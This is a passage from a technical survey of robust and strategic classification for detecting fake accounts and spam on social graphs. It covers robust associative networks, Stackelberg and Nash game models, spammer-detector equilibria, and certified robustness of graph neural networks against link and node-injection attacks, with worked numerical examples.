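| CiteSeer | 1,192 | 953 | citation |

The learner was trained on one half of each collection and tested on the other, and the results were averaged over 20 random splits. The learner was not given the attacker's strength in advance and tuned its settings against a simulated attacker who changed 10% of the links.

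The undefended network became less accurate than a linear SVM after the attacker had changed a small portion of the links. The robust network lost accuracy much more slowly and remained more accurate than the SVM even when the attacker had changed a relatively large share. The attacks did more damage when the researchers withheld informative words, for instance by using only 600 of Cora's 1,433 features, because the classifier then had to rely more on links. Operators therefore gain more by changing links as language models make text less informative.

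The researchers also compared their method with a graph convolutional network, a common type of GNN. They applied the strongest form of Zügner and Günnemann's attack on such networks to both the training and the test data. The GNN trained on labels for 10% of the nodes, used another 10% for tuning, and classified the remaining 80%. Its accuracy dropped a lot, and adversarial training, in which a GNN learns from attacked graphs, did not protect it. The accuracy of the robust associative network hardly changed.

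That comparison favours the associative network, because the attack targeted the weaknesses of a different model. Attacks designed for the associative network lowered its accuracy in the earlier tests. A fairer test would use the strongest known attack on each model, with equal budgets.

Without any attack, the robust network was more accurate than the GNN on Reuters, where about 10% of links join documents of different classes, and slightly less accurate on WebKB. When the researchers removed each of these misleading links with a probability of 50% or 80%, the GNN improved, and did so significantly on WebKB. Robust training therefore lowers accuracy when the links are reliable, but has little downside when many of them are misleading, which is closer to the situation in a social graph with many attack links.

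None of the data contained fake accounts. In Reuters and WebKB, the links came from the wording of the documents, so an attacker could not have changed them without also changing the text. The experiments are good evidence that robust weights withstand the attack they were trained for, but weak evidence of how well those weights would work on a social network.

### What "optimal" covers

The worst-case loss that training minimises is a substitute for the number of errors, but it also limits how many errors an attack can cause in the training network. If the loss is 50, no attack within the budget can make the classifier mislabel more than 50 accounts there. This is because the classifier chooses the labelling with the highest score after an attack. The true labelling scores no higher, so the loss is at least the number of mistakes in the chosen labelling. Relaxation only raises the loss,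 so the guarantee still holds when some steps are inexact. But it doesn't identify which accounts might be mislabelled, and it doesn't cover accounts that join later, which are the ones a platform needs to judge.

The guarantee also assumes an attacker who wants to cause as many mistakes as possible. Making a newspaper's account look fake counts as much as hiding a fake, although most people who run fake accounts only want to hide them. Preparing for both kinds of mistake makes the learner more cautious than it needs to be. Both methods allow additional linear limits on the attacker. A learner could restrict profile changes to fakes and rule out deleting friendships between real users. It could also limit how many real accounts the fakes link to, as Bressan and colleagues do, by adding one variable per real account and requiring it to be at least as large as the variable for each attack link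 to that account.

Choosing the budget seems to be a fairly small problem for profiles, since preparing for a 20% attack reduced accuracy only slightly. A bigger gap is that neither method lets the attacker create new accounts, although this is the easiest change for an operator to make.

Homophily is harder to do without. If links between equal labels always earn the same bonus w, the 155 real and 4 fake friends of an average account in Renren's largest group of fakes favour the label "real" by about 151w, and the profile would have to outweigh that. Learning separate bonuses could help. If a link between two fakes earns a bonus and a link between two real accounts earns none, only the 4 fake friends count. But ordinary users whom the fakes befriended could then look fake too. In Renren's second-largest group, each of these users had about 50 fake friends, which would add 50 bonuses for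 the label "fake". Refused friend requests would help to separate such users from the fakes, but an associative network cannot include a link that suggests two accounts are different. The platform would have to count refusals as a feature of the account that sent the requests.

Network size is another obstacle. Zhou and Vorobeychik's program has a variable for each possible attack link, and there are 9.9 billion such links if 1% of a million accounts are fake. Torkamani's thesis listed scaling to large data sets as an open problem in 2016, and the largest network that Zhou and Vorobeychik later tested had about 1,200 nodes.

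Recent work applies the same mathematics to GNNs, which scale better. *EdgeMask-DG* (2026) trains a GNN together with a second network that gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 to make the GNN's errors as large as possible, with a limit on the average weight. In training, a penalty on the weights replaces the limit, much like the penalty per change in Torkamani and Lowd's proof, and duality again gives an upper bound on the worst case. The method is meant to handle differences between data sets, not attackers. Because a GNN's loss is not convex, the second network may miss the worst weights, and the GNN is then trained against a milder change than the limit allows.

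## Game models of attackers and users who respond to the classifier

Game models assume that people have their own goals, such as getting a story to spread or an account accepted, instead of assuming an attacker who gains from every mistake the classifier makes. Each change these people make takes them effort or money. The aim is to find the classifier that does best once everyone has responded to it.

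### Committing to a rule

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it and chooses a best response. Here the platform leads by publishing a classifier. Most later work uses the formulation of Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*. A classifier f gives each user a label of +1, which users want, or −1. A user with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and picks the x′ that maximises

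f(x′) − c(x, x′)

A user gains 2 when their label changes from −1 to +1, so users change their features only if doing so gets them the +1 label at a cost below 2. The platform's payoff is the probability that a user's final label matches the true label of their original features. Finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard for general costs, but Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for a class of simpler costs, such as a fixed cost for each additional follower.

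In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. An example shows how this differs from commitment. Suppose 100 fake accounts have a trust score of 3 and can raise it for $1 per point, and acceptance is worth $2 per account. Of 1,000 real users, 990 score at least 6 and ten score 4, and none of them change their scores. If the platform accepts everyone with a score of at least 4, all 100 fakes pay $1 and get in. If it requires a score of 5, each fake would have to pay the full $2 that acceptance is worth, so they stay out and the platform wrongly rejects only ten real users. A platform that can commit should therefore require 5.

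This is not a Nash equilibrium, because once the fakes have given up and stayed at 3, the platform could lower the requirement to 4 and make no mistakes until the fakes respond. No pair of fixed choices is stable in this example. Commitment therefore means keeping a rule that looks too strict on current data. A platform that keeps retraining on its latest data will tend to relax the rule that was working.

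### A separate filter for every account

Yu and colleagues apply the Stackelberg model to malicious messages that spread over a social graph. The time a message takes to cross a link is random and depends on the link and the message's features. Each link has a weight for each feature, and r is the weighted sum of the message's features. The message crosses the link within time T with probability 1 − exp(−rT²/2). With T = 1, doubling r from 1 to 2 raises this probability from 39% to 63%.

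Every account has a filter that stops messages whose estimated probability of being malicious exceeds the account's own threshold. Let σ(i, Θ, x) be the number of accounts that message x is expected to reach from account i, where Θ is the list of thresholds. The platform chooses Θ to maximise

α · Σ over benign x and all accounts i of σ(i, Θ, x) − (1 − α) · Σ over malicious x of σ(s, Θ, z(x))

Here α sets the balance between the two aims, s is the account where the attacker starts, and z(x) is the altered version of message x. The attacker sees Θ and chooses s and z to maximise σ(s, Θ, z). The altered message may differ from x by at most ε, and no filter in the network may flag it.

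Separate thresholds let a platform filter strictly only at accounts that can spread a message widely. Suppose one central account has links to 63 outer accounts that have no links to each other. If all thresholds are 0.5, a malicious message that scores 0.4 passes every filter. Lowering only the central account's threshold to 0.3 stops such a message from spreading from one outer account to the other 62. The central account also blocks harmless messages that score between 0.3 and 0.5, but the outer accounts can keep their threshold of 0.5.

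The platform's problem is hard because each change to a threshold changes the attacker's best message. Yu and colleagues solve it approximately:

1. They assume that the platform knows the starting account. The message then spreads along a tree that they can compute in advance.
2. Expected reach has no simple formula, so they replace it with a weighted sum of the numbers r along the tree, in which links near the start can count more.
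3. They replace the attacker's maximisation with the equations that hold at its solution (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions), using a smooth approximation of the yes-or-no filters. This leaves a single optimisation problem.
4. From these equations they compute how the attacker's best message shifts when a threshold changes, and they improve the thresholds by gradient descent.
5. They then drop the assumption about the starting account. They repeat the earlier steps for every possible start, let the attacker respond freely to each resulting defence, and keep the defence with the best outcome for the platform.

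Step 5 is a heuristic with no guarantee of finding the best defence. If two accounts are equally good places to start, the best defence may be a compromise between them, but each candidate on the list is designed for only one starting account. The approximations in steps 2 and 3 can also keep the platform from finding the best thresholds.

The tests used 4,601 emails, each with 57 features, on synthetic networks of 64 accounts. Some networks had a few very well-connected accounts, while others were "small worlds", with tight local clusters and short paths between them. Yu and colleagues trained an ordinary spam classifier on 3,681 emails, tuned the thresholds on 460 and tested on the other 460. They compared their method with three others:

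- The baseline put the same classifier at every account with a threshold of 0.5.
- Retraining repeatedly added altered spam to the training data, again with a threshold of 0.5 everywhere.
- The third method adjusted the threshold of only one account and ignored the attacker.

The budget, a limit on the squared distance between the original and altered message, ranged from 0.001 to 0.01. Each feature lay between 0 and 1, so at the largest budget the attacker could change one feature by a tenth of its range, or all 57 by about 1.3% each. The new method did best at every budget except the smallest, where the attacker could change very little. Its lead was largest at 0.01 and on networks with a few very well-connected accounts. Adjusting a single threshold came second and often beat retraining, so in these tests accounting for a filter's position in the network often helped more than preparing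 for altered messages.

The new method may have benefited from the model's rule that an attacker who cannot get a message past all 64 filters sends the original unaltered. A platform could exploit this rule by making one filter so strict that nothing passes it, but a real attacker would then send a message that passes the other 63. The tests also used random link weights, so they don't show how the wording of a real message affects its spread.

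This attacker can start from any account, including the most popular real one, but it cannot create accounts or change links. The model therefore suits somebody who has hijacked an account, or persuaded its owner to share a story, better than it suits an operator who has to build up fake accounts.

### Malicious operators and ordinary users

A typical user in strategic classification, such as a loan applicant, wants approval and doesn't care how accurate the bank's classifier is. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, stress that this is not a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. If an applicant who would repay the loan tidies up the application and is approved, both sides gain. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that gaming harms the learner only when the user doesn't deserve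 the favourable label.

Detection of fake accounts fits this model fairly well, because real users and the owners of fake accounts both want to be labelled "real". A real user who adds a photograph to look more genuine helps the detector, while a minimax attacker would try to make that user look fake. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) measured how much accuracy is lost by training against a fully malicious attacker, using a standard set of small images in ten classes. An ordinary classifier correctly labelled 93.1% of unaltered images, while one trained against that attacker correctly labelled 79.8%. The second classifier's accuracy fell to 45.5% when the malicious attacker altered the images, but averaged 69.9% against opponents who each wanted only one particular wrong label per class.

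Ehrenberg and colleagues propose training only against opponents whose goals the learner considers plausible. This loses less accuracy, but the learner may be wrong about the goals. For example, a platform that prepares only for operators hiding fake accounts would be vulnerable to someone who wants a rival's real account banned.

Defending against gaming also burdens ordinary users. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) cites several studies in which a more robust classifier increased this burden and made outcomes less fair. In the example with trust scores, the ten real users with a score of 4 lose access because of what the fakes might do. If they understood the rule, they could spend 1 unit of effort to get in, which they would not need to do without the fakes.

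Some changes that users make are real improvements. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) lets users disclose their features honestly with no effort, fake them with a little or improve them with a lot. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) show that when changes can improve the true label, the best threshold on a single feature is no lower than the one for users who never respond and no higher than the one for users who only game. A fake account stays fake however much its profile improves, so a detector of fakes gains nothing from setting its threshold below the one for users who only game. A filter for abusive behaviour might gain from a lower threshold, because an account that stops sending spam to avoid the filter has done what the platform wanted.

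### Responses that spread along links

Early work on strategic classification judged each user separately, so nobody had to consider what other users did. In Eilat, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2022), *Strategic Classification with Graph Neural Networks*, a user's label also depends on the neighbours' features. The classifier combines them into

φᵢ = (1 − α)xᵢ + αx̄ᵢ

where xᵢ is the user's own list of features, x̄ᵢ is a weighted average of the neighbours' lists, and α (a different quantity from Yu and colleagues' α) is the influence of the graph. The user gets the favourable label if θ·φᵢ + b is at least zero, where θ and b are learned weights. A larger α gives users less control over their own label, but their neighbours' changes affect it more.

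A user's best response now depends on what the neighbours will do, which the user doesn't know. Eilat and colleagues therefore assume that users respond in rounds, each time to the features they saw in the previous round. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) instead evaluates a classifier at a Nash equilibrium among the users, but in its model users affect one another's costs and the classifier uses only each user's own features.

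Suppose each user has one feature and needs a score of at least 0. Raising the feature costs 1 per point. The score is a quarter of the user's own feature plus three quarters of the neighbour's.

- User 1 has no neighbour and a feature of −1, so the score is −1. Raising the feature to 0 costs 1, and user 1 does so.
- User 2 has a feature of −1.5 and user 1 as a neighbour. At first the score is −1.125, and user 2 would have to pay 4.5 to reach 0. After user 1's change it is −0.375, and user 2 pays 1.5.
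- User 3 has a feature of 1 and user 2 as a neighbour. The score starts at −0.875 and rises to 0.25 once user 2 has changed, so user 3 gets the label for free.

Eilat and colleagues call people like user 3 hitchhikers. They prove that every user changes features at most once, because a change takes the user exactly to the boundary and later changes by others can only help. The process ends after at most as many rounds as there are users, and in the worst case it lasts about that long, with a large share of users changing only near the end. A learner that looks one round ahead can miss most of the gaming, but it can also stop a whole cascade by rejecting one user. In the example, a rule strict enough to make user 1 give up would have kept out all three.

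To train a classifier that anticipates these rounds, Eilat and colleagues use a formula for the smallest sufficient change:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ − (θ·φᵢ + b) / (‖θ‖² · wᵢ) · θ

where wᵢ is the weight of the user's own features in φᵢ. Users make this change only if they lack the favourable label and the cost is low enough. The method replaces these two conditions with smooth functions, so that a small change in θ causes a small change in the response. One round of responses then becomes a layer of the neural network. Stacking three such layers simulates three rounds, and ordinary gradient descent can train the classifier on the features that users would end up with.

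The tests used three citation networks with simulated responses. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Data | Users respond, classifier ignores it | Users respond, classifier anticipates it | Nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 52.6 | 77.5 | 88.0 |
| CiteSeer | 61.1 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| PubMed | 19.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 |

Anticipating responses recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy on Cora and 88% on the other two datasets. Three layers were enough, although the responses took 7 to 11 rounds to finish.

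The PubMed result is less impressive than it looks. The classifier was wrong about only 8.7% of nodes before gaming, and gaming can't take the favourable label from anyone who already has it. For the classifier's accuracy to fall to 19%, at most about 28% of nodes can have deserved that label. Rejecting everybody would therefore have been right at least 72% of the time, and the robust classifier beats that rule by at most about ten percentage points.

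In a separate test on artificial data, a classifier that ignored gaming did best with α at about 0.7 when nobody responded. When users did respond, its accuracy was lowest with α at about 0.75. The reliance on neighbours that is best on honest data can thus be nearly the worst once people respond. Torkamani and Lowd's plain associative network had a similar problem, as its mistakes spread along the links under strong attacks.

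In Eilat and colleagues' model, each user acts alone, which suits loan applicants but not a botnet operator. Suppose user 1 in the example had a feature of −3. Raising it to 0 would cost 3 for a label worth 2, so user 1 would do nothing and the cascade would never start. For an operator who ran all three accounts, changing the first would cost 3 and the second 1.5, a total of 4.5 for three labels worth 6. A classifier trained on self-interested individuals would not account for this coordination.

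### Users who choose their links

No strategic classification model yet seems to let users choose their links. The closest recent work is about attacks. *LiSA* (2025) allows for real users refusing a fake account's link request. Its attacker adds a group of fake accounts designed to make the platform's link recommender help create links to the target.

In a model where users choose their links, the difficulty of forming a link would depend on the links a user already has, because mutual friends made acceptance more likely in the Facebook experiment. A best response would therefore include the order of requests as well as their number, and the recipients of the requests would also be players.

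If accounts could choose their links, the proof that users respond at most once would also fail. It relies on no user's change hurting another user, but a fake account with poor features can push a real user's score below the boundary by linking to them. The real user might then have to improve their profile again or drop the link, and the responses might never stop.

### Spammers and detectors in equilibrium

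In *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning* (Dou, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the attacker can add links. The graph joins accounts to the products they review, and a spammer adds links by posting fake reviews from accounts it controls. The spammer's payoff is the increase in a product's estimated revenue from fake reviews that the detector misses. Reviews from "elite" accounts, defined in the tests as those with more than ten reviews, have an additional effect on revenue. The platform aims to minimize this increase, so the game is zero-sum.

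The spammer mixes five tactics, four that use elite accounts and one that uses new accounts for a single review each. The platform learns how to weight the suspicion scores of five existing detectors and adds them up. In each of 50 training episodes, the spammer draws a tactic for each product and the platform removes the 1% of reviews that look most suspicious. The spammer then becomes more likely to use tactics that had above-average payoffs, and the platform shifts its weights so that reviews that did a lot of damage would score higher next time. The training aims for a Nash equilibrium, but the usual theorems do not guarantee that one exists, because removing a fixed share of reviews makes the payoff jump as the weights change.

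The results for single detectors on Yelp reviews from Chicago include an equilibrium. If the spammer posts from randomly chosen elite accounts, the best of the five detectors is Fraudar, which limits the effect to 4.896 on the paper's revenue scale. If the platform uses Fraudar, none of the spammer's other four tactics has a larger effect. Neither side can gain by switching, so picking one of the five detectors at random each time could not reduce the effect below 4.896 either. The benefit of the learned weights must therefore come from combining several detectors' scores for the same review, which can expose spam that each detector misses on its own.

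The one-review accounts had an effect of less than 0.6 against every detector. Most of the detectors could catch as many as 80% of all fake reviews but hardly reduce the effect on revenue, because the reviews they missed came from elite accounts.

In tests with new spamming accounts, the learned combination allowed less revenue manipulation than any single detector on two of three Yelp data sets. Fraudar did better on the third, where more of the elite accounts had over 100 reviews and formed the dense groups that Fraudar detects. These tests drew the five tactics at random with equal probability, so they measured average performance, whereas an equilibrium is supposed to protect against the spammer's best choice. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that a spammer may use a tactic not in the training set.

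### Known costs, known classifiers and rational responses

A Stackelberg model has to specify how hard or undesirable each manipulation is for the attacker, and the learner may get this wrong. Hardt and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed, for instance, that gaining followers was ten times as hard as adding words, and that spammers would be reluctant to remove a web address because the spam would lose its purpose. They trained their classifier on a deliberately incorrect version of these assumptions. It still outperformed a standard classifier, even when spammers made only small changes. The spammers were simulated, however, and always found their best response.

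Levanon and Rosenfeld suggest training against the worst cost function in a plausible set, which brings back some of the caution of minimax training. For links on a social platform, the set would have to be wide because the cost of a link depends so much on mutual friends.

The models also assume that people know the classifier. Yu and colleagues' attacker even knows how fast each link passes on each kind of message, which an outsider could hardly find out. Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the classifier secret is not a reliable defence, because details leak and people can learn from the decisions they see. Secrecy can also harm users who would otherwise be accepted. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), users of a lending network guess the rule from their neighbours' results. One user would have got a loan with her true features, but nearly all her neighbours had been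 refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was refused too. An operator with many disposable accounts can test the rule much more thoroughly than she could.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya in which a smartphone app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to a decision rule. According to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), participants who knew the rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though by widely varying amounts. Those who didn't know it often failed to move in the right direction. Even so, rules that took the costs of manipulation into account did substantially better than standard machine learning. A model that assumes users are rational can therefore be useful even when the assumption is only roughly true.

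Professional operators have more practice and more at stake than those participants, so they probably come closer to a best response. But they are not perfectly rational. The operator of the Twitter botnet, for example, let its accounts post ChatGPT's refusals. Preparing for a perfect response is safe in a zero-sum game, where any other response does less damage. In other games it can reduce accuracy. If a platform raises its threshold because it expects every real user to adapt, it rejects those who don't.

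Most of this theory also depends on linear classifiers, for which the best response is easy to compute. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows that non-linear classifiers lose some of their flexibility once people respond to them. If users can change their features by a distance of up to 1, everyone within that distance of an accepted profile can get accepted too. No classifier, however complex, can then accept only a small cluster of profiles and reject the ones just outside it. Eilat and colleagues' network is also linear, and their proof that users respond at most once does not apply to the non-linear GNNs that many detectors use.

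## Certificates that a prediction survives a bounded change

A certificate proves that no manipulation within a stated budget can change a prediction. Unlike most guarantees in game models, it does not require a linear classifier or assumptions about what attackers want. Most certificates for GNNs combine many separate votes and bound how many the attacker can change, so they work for almost any GNN.

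### Stable predictions can be wrong

A certified prediction can still be wrong. Suppose the toy detector, which flags accounts whose average score is at least 0.5, judges a fake account like the average one in Renren's largest group, with 155 real friends who score 0.1 each and 4 fake friends who score 0.9 each. Including the account's own score of 0.9, the average is (5 × 0.9 + 155 × 0.1) / 160 = 0.125, so the detector labels the account real. Raising the average to 0.5 would take 150 more fake friends, so this incorrect label is certain to survive the addition of up to 149.

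Researchers usually report certified accuracy. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and certain not to change. Computing it requires true labels, which a live platform lacks for new accounts, so a certificate for a new account shows that the prediction is stable but not that it is correct.

High certified accuracy can also be easy to get. If 1% of accounts are fake, a detector that labels every account real has a certified accuracy of 99% against any attack. A classifier that looks only at profiles is unaffected by any number of changed links. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a certificate against link changes trivial if its certified accuracy is below the accuracy of a profile-only classifier.

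A platform can use certificates without seeing the graph as it was before an attack. Suppose the prediction on the current graph would stay the same if up to ten links were added or removed, and the attacker has changed at most ten. The original graph then differs from the current one by at most ten links, so the classifier would have made the same prediction without the attack.

### Randomised smoothing

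Randomised smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a graph, classifies an account in each copy and returns the most common label. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) used it to certify the predictions of any graph neural network (GNN) against changed links. If the alterations delete links at random, they often delete the attacker's links, and those copies get the same label they would have got without the attack.

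Lai and colleagues adapted the method to node injection. Their version deletes each link with probability pₑ and each account, together with all its links, with probability pₙ. Suppose the attacker adds ρ accounts with up to τ links each. A new account loses all its links if the method deletes the account itself, or if for every link it deletes either the link or the account at the other end. The probability that this happens to all the new accounts is at least

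q = (pₙ + (1 − pₙ)(pₑ + pₙ − pₑpₙ)^τ)^ρ

With pₙ = 0.9 and pₑ = 0.8, ten new accounts with five links each lose all 50 links in about 91% of copies. The attacker can then change at most 9% of the votes, so the prediction is safe if the leading label is more than 18 percentage points ahead of the next. Deleting only links would almost never remove all 50, since 0.8⁵⁰ is about 0.00001.

The theorem in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* requires a smaller lead, about 10 points in this example, but its proof seems to omit the possibility that deleting a real account at the end of an attack link can itself affect the vote. Both conditions fail for every account once q drops to one half, because no lead can exceed 100 points. The vote shares are estimates from 100,000 random copies, so the guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

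Lai and colleagues tested the method on two citation networks, Cora-ML and Citeseer, each with about 3,000 papers sorted by subject. When an attacker could add ten nodes with five links each, the method's certified accuracy was 72.9% on Cora-ML and 66.6% on Citeseer, while smoothing that deleted only links could not certify any nodes. Without an attack, the method correctly classified 73.5% of nodes on Cora-ML and 67.4% on Citeseer, compared with 80.9% and 70.5% for link deletion alone.

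These results are weaker evidence about links than they seem. The method could certify predictions against a useful number of new nodes only when pₙ and pₑ were both above 0.7. At those settings, the node being classified loses all its links in more than 70% of copies, and in those copies the GNN can use only the node's own features. Those copies all give the same prediction, and because they are the majority, they decide the outcome. Links may have helped the network during training, but the finished classifier in effect uses only profiles, so no number of new accounts could change its predictions.

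Poisoning is harder to certify because each random copy needs its own training run, and Lai and colleagues used 1,000 copies. They got the best results by counting a copy's vote only if the node still had links in that copy, so every counted vote used links. This variant's guarantee holds only if the attacker at most doubles the number of links of any existing node. In one setting on Cora-ML, accuracy without an attack was 78.4%, and certified accuracy fell from 53.3% against 10 new nodes to 2.1% against 50. Under an actual attack with 50 nodes, accuracy was still 76.2%. But the same attack lowered the accuracy of an undefended GNN only from 81.6% to 76.4%, so it was too weak to show how much the certificate underestimates worst-case accuracy.

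### Partition and vote

*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced random copies with a fixed division of the graph. A hash function assigns each link to one of, say, 60 groups, using only the identifiers of the two nodes the link connects. Each group keeps all the nodes but only its own links. A GNN classifies each group separately, and the label with the most votes wins. Adding or removing one link never moves another, so each change affects only one group and at most one vote.

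Suppose 41 groups vote "fake" and 19 vote "real". If an attacker changes ten links, at most ten votes switch, which leaves a strict majority of 31 to 29 for "fake". An eleventh change could produce a tie. In general, the prediction survives

M = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − t) / 2⌋

changes, where N₁ and N₂ are the votes for the leading label and the next, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the next label and 0 otherwise. Here M is 10 or 11, depending on the rule for ties. Even a unanimous vote of 60 groups can't guarantee more than 30 changes.

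This guarantee holds with certainty, unlike that of smoothing. Xia and colleagues also prove that no larger budget can be guaranteed without some information about the GNN. Their method classifies whole graphs, such as proteins, and on eight standard collections it outperformed three methods based on random sampling. To guard against altered features too, it divides the nodes' features into groups and takes one vote for each pairing of a link group with a feature group. With 60 groups of each, there would be 3,600 votes, and one changed link could affect 60 of them.

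### New accounts with many links

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) extended the approach to classifying single nodes and to attackers who add new nodes. Grouping by links protects poorly against them. If a new account makes 155 links, the hash function spreads them over about 56 of the 60 groups on average. Each link counts as a possible lost vote under the guarantee, so this one account exceeds a budget of ten many times over.

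Li and Wang group links by the account that sends information along them. In a GNN, information flows both ways along a friendship, so they split each link between accounts u and v into a message from u to v and another from v to u. All messages that u sends go into u's group. A new account therefore sends messages in only one group. It receives messages in other groups but passes nothing on there, so it can change at most one vote about an existing account, however many links it has. The 41–19 vote thus survives any ten new accounts.

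Simpler divisions don't achieve this. If each account appeared in only one group, it would get only one vote. If each group kept every link of its own accounts in both directions, information from a new account could still reach other groups through that account's neighbours.

Grouping by sender helps a real user whom an operator surrounds with new fakes, but it is less useful when the account under test is itself fake. Its real friends send their messages in their own groups, so eleven new friends can change eleven votes. Li and Wang's theorem also covers rewritten profiles, counting one vote for each. That count is correct for other accounts' profiles, but the account under test appears with its own profile in every group, so an operator who rewrites that profile may change all 60 votes. Gosch and colleagues make this objection to a later method that divides the graph in the same way.

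In Li and Wang's tests on four standard networks, the division lowered an ordinary GNN's accuracy by at most five percentage points. On an Amazon network of 2.4 million products, using 80 groups lowered accuracy from 72% to 68% and increased testing time from 1.1 to 107 seconds. On Cora-ML, smoothing took 1,658 seconds, while the new method took about 7.

They report a certified accuracy of about 70% against 200 changes, which requires at least 400 groups, a large number for such sparse networks. A node has a neighbour in at most as many groups as it has links. In all other groups, the same GNN receives only the node's own features and casts the same vote. The average node on Cora-ML has fewer than six links, so with 400 groups its features alone would determine at least 394 votes. For comparison, Gosch and colleagues measured 74% accuracy on Cora-ML for a classifier that ignored links.

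The limit is stricter if an account's profile is misleading and only its links indicate the correct label. Suppose the account has d informative links and there are k groups. If k is at least d, at most d groups vote correctly and at least k − d vote wrongly, so the correct label leads by at most 2d − k votes, which is no more than d. If k is smaller than d, the lead cannot exceed k. In both cases, the correct prediction can be guaranteed to survive at most d/2 changes, and adding groups can't raise that limit.

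### Certificates for many accounts at once

A certificate for a single account's prediction assumes that the attacker spends the whole budget on that account. Certifying 100 accounts this way in effect allows the attacker to build a different graph against each one, but a real attacker has to use the same graph against all of them. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore calculates how many predictions one attack could change in total.

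They use the same smoothing as before and assume the worst whenever a message from a new account gets through the random deletions. Each prediction's lead is then safe as long as the probability of receiving such a message stays below a threshold. The attacker places a limited number of links to push as many accounts as possible over their thresholds. Finding the best placement is NP-hard, so the researchers allow fractional links and solve a linear program, which may overstate the damage but never understates it. The calculation took about a minute for 140 new accounts.

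On Citeseer, with up to 140 new nodes of four links each, at least 81.2% of 100 test nodes were certain to keep their labels. The single-prediction method could certify none, because q falls to one half at 45 new nodes regardless of which node the attacker chooses. A rough calculation gives a figure similar to the 81.2%. With pₑ = 0.9 and pₙ = 0.8, a direct link survives in 2% of copies, so the attacker needs about 35 links to one node to overcome a unanimous vote. The 560 available links are enough to change 16 nodes, so the other 84 keep their labels.

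Against only 20 new nodes, the older certificate did slightly better, covering all the test nodes while the newer one covered 97%. A platform can compute both and use the better one. Lai and colleagues measured the 81.2% on test nodes chosen from those the classifier already labelled correctly, so certified accuracy over all nodes would be lower. The settings behind that figure also delete most nodes from each copy, so most votes again depend mainly on the features.

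A collective certificate doesn't identify which predictions will survive, so it is of little use to a newspaper that wants assurance about its own account.

### Certificates against poisoned training data

Partition and vote can also protect a model's training. In *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) divide the training graph into groups and train a separate classifier on each. If they group by link, a changed link affects one classifier. If they group by sender, it can affect two, because its two messages may be in different groups and so train different classifiers, but a new account still affects only one.

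The largest possible budget is 25 changes with 50 groups and 30 with 60. On Cora-ML with 60 groups, accuracy was 67.5% without an attack, and certified accuracy against 25 changes was 58.8%. An ordinary GNN classified about 73% of nodes correctly. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker's new accounts have no training labels. This assumption fails on platforms that label long-lived accounts as real, because fakes that last long enough get labels too.

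Gosch and colleagues repeated these tests with the published code and found that on every data set the certified accuracy was below the accuracy of a profile-only classifier. That classifier is hard to beat on these networks, as their accuracy figures without an attack show:

| Data | Profile-only classifier | Ordinary GNN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| CiteSeer | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% |
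| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% |

With more than about 30 groups on Cora-ML, each group had so few links that the combined vote was less accurate than the profile-only classifier. Dividing the training labels caused a similar problem. With 80 groups, each classifier had about ten labels for seven subjects, and the vote's accuracy fell to around 40%.

One remedy is for each group to fill in its missing labels or links. For labels, a group first spreads those it has along the links, then trains a GNN and adds the GNN's most confident predictions as further labels. For links, it trains a GNN on the few it has and adds new ones between nodes that the GNN confidently puts in the same class. A second GNN then learns from the enlarged group. No group uses another's labels or links, so each poisoned item still affects only one vote.

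This raised accuracy without an attack to between 70% and 80% in most tests. Against changed links, the researchers could use 800 groups, which allow a budget of at most 400 changes. Certified accuracy stayed above the profile-only baseline over part of that range. But each group on Cora-ML then had only about ten real links among 2,810 nodes, so most of the improvement probably came from the added links, which the GNN had inferred largely from features. A fairer comparison would give the profile-only classifier the same extra training.

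The certificates against wrong labels seem more promising for platforms. With 80 groups, they can cover at most 40 wrong labels, but more labels allow more groups, and a large platform has many labels. Gosch and colleagues describe a similar method for images that used 1,000 groups on 50,000 training images and had a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 wrong labels. Their own method for labels also worked on a citation network of 169,343 papers, while the one for links was too slow at that size. Guarding against both kinds of poisoning at once allowed only about ten groups on the smaller networks, and hardly any prediction was certain to survive even one change.

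Both remedies need homophily. On artificial networks with two classes of equal size, the certificates became useful when at least 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and gave strong results above 70%. These thresholds don't apply to a platform where few accounts are fake, because most links there would join accounts with the same label even if links were random.

### Certified budgets and real fake accounts

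The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes certified methods based on random noise as limited to restricted attack models and modest budgets. How modest these budgets are depends on what the operators of fake accounts can do. Lai and colleagues limit each new account to between four and ten links, reasoning that attackers want to avoid notice. In the Facebook experiment, an automated account could eventually gain almost 14 friends a day, and the fake accounts in Renren's largest group averaged 155 real friends.

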